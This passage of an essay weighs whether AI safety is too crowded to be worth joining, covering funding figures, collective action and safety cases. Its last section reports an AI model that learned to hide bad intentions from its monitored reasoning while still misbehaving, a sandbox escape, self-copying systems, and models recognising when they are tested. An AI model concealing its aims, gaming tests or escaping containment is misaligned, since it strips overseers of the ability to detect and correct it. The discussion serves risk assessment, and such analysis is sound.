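where *k* and *c* are constants. The slope of this curve is *k*/*R*, so that is about what one more unit of effort adds. If other people put in ten times as much effort, the next unit is worth a tenth as much.

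The danger may still be large. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening when the world has spent $10 million on preventing it, and each tenfold increase in spending lowers that chance by two percentage points. Once the world has spent $1 billion, the chance is still 6%, but an extra dollar reduces it by a hundredth as much as it would have at $10 million.

The value of the next dollar also depends on *k*, which is larger when more is at stake or when effort reduces the danger more easily. Suppose one danger receives $10 million in funding and another receives $100 million. If *k* is the same for both, another dollar does ten times as much good on the first. But if the second threatens ten times as many lives and is just as easy to reduce, its *k* is ten times as large, and another dollar does equal good on either. Knowing that a field is crowded is therefore not enough to judge how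 much good more funding would do there.

Cotton-Barratt checked the law against a simple model in which people work simultaneously on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. When total effort rose from 200 units to 1,000, the value of the next unit fell to about a quarter of what it had been, while the law predicts a fifth. When effort then doubled to 2,000, the value fell by a factor of about 1.4 instead of two. He suspects that real fields follow the law more closely, because research usually raises new questions, whereas the problems in his model run out.

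The law is least reliable near the beginning and end of a field. It also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the others, which may not be true of AI safety if nearly everything depends on learning to control systems more capable than people. Cotton-Barratt argues that even then, the *expected* benefit of working on one problem of unknown difficulty often grows roughly with the logarithm of effort.

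### How much effort AI safety receives

Spending on AI safety is growing rapidly. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training new people. In September 2026 it expected to commit over $1 billion that year.

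Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, including Coefficient Giving. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of the figures are guesses, and the totals include some money twice because some funders give to others on the list. The estimate for 2026 includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by 1 November had not published a list of its AI safety grants. It also includes $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, a target from a web page that Longview has since taken down. On the other hand, the totals leave out what AI developers spend on their own safety teams.

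The number of people working on existential risks from AI is just as uncertain. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by 80,000 Hours, cites a 2025 count of 1,100. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, thinks this is probably too low because it covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, and estimates a few thousand instead. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd is fairly confident that thousands of people work on misalignment, not tens of thousands. For comparison, the World Health Organization employs over 8,000 people, and the Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000.

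If yearly spending is a fair stand-in for *R*, and *k* has stayed the same, a dollar given to AI safety in 2026 does about 30% as much good as one given in 2025. But *k* has probably risen, because AI systems have become more capable and there is more to study. If *k* has more than tripled, an extra dollar does at least as much good as before, but nobody can measure *k* well enough to tell whether it has.

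The argument may also have more force for money than for labour. Coefficient Giving says that it is limited mainly by staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It is trying to recruit those people, so it has some reason to emphasise the shortage. If it is right, though, a donor with $1,000 has a better case for giving elsewhere than an experienced security engineer has for working elsewhere.

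Someone planning a career also has to estimate future effort. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that philanthropists could spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year across a broad range of causes. Five per cent of the lower figure would equal the entire total projected for 2026 in Manifund's list. A student who needs five years of training should care more about how crowded the field will be when she finishes than about how crowded it is today.

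### Asking which problems others will solve

A field can be crowded overall and still have neglected parts. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million in 2026 for Resolution, a new organisation doing alignment research. One more researcher with the same plan might add little, but she might add a great deal by working on a question that only two other people are studying.

Barnett applied this point well in 2023. He expected governments to regulate AI more strictly, so he urged people worried about AI to consider what others had an incentive to do anyway and spend their own time on the rest. He thought they no longer needed to push as hard for regulation and could do more good by making sure the rules were well designed.

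Barnett cited the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 as a warning. It banned people from bypassing the digital locks on films, music and software, even for purposes that infringed no copyright. Some critics think this discouraged research on cryptography and left computers less secure. Barnett also feared that others would neglect the problem that AI systems' values might drift over the long term.

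This is a sound use of the argument because it makes a separate claim about each problem and leaves its user with something to do. Its weak point is the forecast his advice depended on. A campaigner who took the advice in 2023 should have reconsidered it when Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

### When everybody takes the same advice

If one of a town's 40 volunteer firefighters leaves to coach a children's football team, reasoning that the other 39 can manage, she is probably right, and the town may be better off. But if all 40 leave for the same reason on the same evening, the town has no fire brigade.

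The logarithmic formula shows how the calculation goes wrong. If 3,000 people work on a danger, the loss when one leaves is about *k*/3,000. Suppose 2,700 of them leave because each has worked out that their own departure would cause only this loss. 2,700 such losses add up to 0.9*k*, but the true loss is *k* ln 10, or about 2.3*k*. Each departure makes the remaining people more valuable, so later departures cause a larger loss than the first.

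In principle the advice then corrects itself, because with only 300 people left, a newcomer would do ten times as much good as before. But somebody has to notice the shortage, and replacements may need years of training, so the danger could arrive before they are ready.

A nurse who spends her career on malaria instead of AI reduces the effort on AI by at most one person. She can still vote for a government that inspects AI companies, and she can change her mind if the inspectors report trouble. But a society that stops paying for inspectors and reading about accidents loses its protection and its way of discovering the mistake.

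80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* calls the general error "single-player" thinking, in which a person chooses the best action on the assumption that nobody else will react to it. This works well enough when the others don't notice or don't care, but it fails in a community whose members share a goal. Suppose a research institute needs $100,000. Other donors would probably fill the gap in time, so a donor who thinks her gift will pay for work that would otherwise never happen is probably wrong. She would also be wrong to decide that her gift is worthless, because it frees those donors to pay for something else.

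80,000 Hours recommends that people ask how the whole group should divide its time and money, and then do what moves the group closer to that division. Otherwise, two researchers who see that nobody is studying a danger might both switch to it and leave their old field empty. If they talk first, the one with more suitable skills can switch.

On some problems, one person's contribution is useful only if many others contribute too. *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations* (Dietz, 2019) gives a simplified example with two donors. Each can give money directly to the poor, which lifts one person out of poverty, or pay for a campaign to remove restrictions on immigration. The campaign lifts millions out of poverty if both donors support it, but achieves nothing if only one does. When both give directly to the poor, neither can do more good by switching alone, although they could do vastly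 more by switching together.

The philosopher Brian Berkey objects that it would be unreasonable to ask a donor to support a campaign that will fail for lack of other supporters. Dietz agrees that each donor should do the most good she can as an individual, but thinks the two donors also have a duty as a group. People who doubt that groups have duties can still accept that the donors should talk to each other before they give.

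An international agreement to limit dangerous AI systems may be like Dietz's campaign, in that a few supporters would achieve almost nothing but enough of them might achieve a lot. The formula *k*/*R* is a poor guide in such cases because an additional supporter can become more valuable as others join. Dietz also points out that advice to seek neglected causes may keep a movement away from politics, where campaigns often already get a lot of attention.

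### Five questions and a form for the answer

The five premises of the causal reading can be turned into questions for anyone who claims that others have a danger under control:

1. Who is acting, and have they started?
2. What exactly are they acting against?
3. How have they tested their protection, and against how capable an opponent?
4. What reason do they have to continue?
5. What harm is left over, and could people recover from it?

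Saying that AI companies have safety teams answers only the first question. A fuller answer would look like a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain have to write safety cases.

A safety case starts with a specific claim, divides it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. An AI developer might claim that its chatbot will not enable a novice to produce a dangerous virus. It could support the claim with a trial in which novices did no better in the laboratory with the chatbot than without it. If the trial found that the chatbot helped, the developer would have to show that its filters would block that help. This would include reporting what share of disguised requests the filters caught in tests and explaining why nobody could bypass the filters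 by stealing the model. The developer should also say when the case expires, such as when a more capable version comes out.

Writing the argument down makes its gaps easier to find. Chalmers left the lifeboat rule unchanged partly because newer ships were stronger. In a safety case, he would have had to say how much flooding a ship of the *Titanic*'s size could survive and how he knew.

A safety case can still be wrong, particularly when the company that writes it wants permission to sell its product. An inspector who accepts the company's description will repeat the FAA's mistake with MCAS, so somebody independent should try to refute the case. Somebody also has to decide what counts as "safe enough", which depends on how much harm a failure could do.

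### Routine spam and fraud

For ordinary AI-written spam and fraud, all five questions have fairly good answers. Mail providers, banks and the police are already acting against both. Most of their defences work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Criminals test these defences every day, and customers report much of what gets through. A bank that relaxed its checks would lose money, so it has a reason to keep them. The remaining losses can be very painful for the victims, but no single fraud is too large for society to recover from.

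The second question has the weakest answer. 80,000 Hours mentions criminals who use fake videos of senior employees to authorise money transfers. A mail filter can't stop a video call, and the bank sees a payment that a real employee has approved. Requiring a second person to confirm large payments through another channel can reduce this danger, but only at companies that have adopted the rule.

Banking and security specialists mostly have routine fraud under control, so people outside those industries can reasonably leave it to them, apart from protecting their own accounts. If AI made fraud much worse, banks and customers would notice the losses, and there would be time to respond.

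### Biological weapons

Several groups are working to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, some suppliers screen orders for genetic material, and laboratories control access to dangerous germs. Coefficient Giving increased its biosecurity spending from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. Governments also fund this work, so total effort has probably grown proportionally less.

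These protections hinder some attackers more than others. A novice who asks a commercial chatbot for help may face the developer's filters and then the difficulty of laboratory work. A trained biologist with an open-weight model avoids the filters and already has the laboratory skills, so controls on materials are the main remaining obstacle.

The tests are also incomplete. The trial by Hong and colleagues was fairly reassuring, but it covered only novices and mid-2025 models. It also measured how much AI helps, not whether safeguards would stop an attack. Covert orders for dangerous genetic material could test the suppliers, much as fake bombs tested airport screeners.

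AI developers have mixed incentives to maintain their safeguards. They would suffer badly if their model contributed to an attack, but most of the safeguards are voluntary, and OpenAI may adjust its own in response to what a rival does. The harm that safeguards fail to prevent could include a pandemic, so even a very low failure rate may be too high.

The existing constraints are a good reason to doubt that just anyone with a chatbot will soon be able to make a plague. They may also justify someone without relevant skills working on something else, but they don't justify a government leaving the matter to AI companies.

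### Loss of human control

People also disagree about whether others will prevent highly capable AI systems from escaping human control. Some optimists argue that the market will, because nobody would buy a household robot that tried to overpower its owner. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* replies that this works only for faults buyers can see. A system that hid its aims well enough would look like an excellent product until it was too late.

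Another argument is that researchers already have good techniques for shaping and understanding AI systems. 80,000 Hours answers that the people who developed these techniques often aren't confident they will keep working as systems improve. Some techniques can also hide the problem. When OpenAI penalised a model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning, the model learned to conceal them and continued to misbehave.

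Developers could also keep a system in a closed environment or switch it off. But many commercial systems already have internet access because it makes them more useful, and a single flaw can defeat a closed environment, as OpenAI found in July 2026. Switching off one computer would not be enough if a system had copied itself to many others. 80,000 Hours compares this problem to the difficulty of getting rid of computer viruses.

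80,000 Hours encourages people to work on this danger, so it replies as an advocate, and there are serious arguments on the other side. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has pointed out that a system gains from seeking power only if it has large-scale or long-term goals, and future systems may not develop any. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who argue that AI is easy to control, think training is unlikely to produce systems that plot in secret, because plotting does not help with the tasks they are rewarded for.

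These arguments are about how likely the danger is, and they leave a risk that somebody has to manage. According to 80,000 Hours, Belrose and Pope still put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. 80,000 Hours also describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which forecasters with strong records put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. Even a 0.38% chance corresponds to about 30 million expected deaths.

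The answers to the five questions are therefore poor. A few thousand people are working on the problem, many on the right part of it, but they have no reliable test for a system that can recognise when it is being tested. Commercial pressure keeps developers working mainly on faults that customers notice, and developers can abandon their own promises, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The worst outcome would be permanent. It is hard to see how a developer could now write a convincing safety case for a system much more capable than the people examining it.

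Others are working on the danger, but they have not yet shown that they can control it. A person may still have good reasons to choose another cause, such as rare skills in a different field. She should base that choice on what she can contribute there, not on the belief that the danger is under control.
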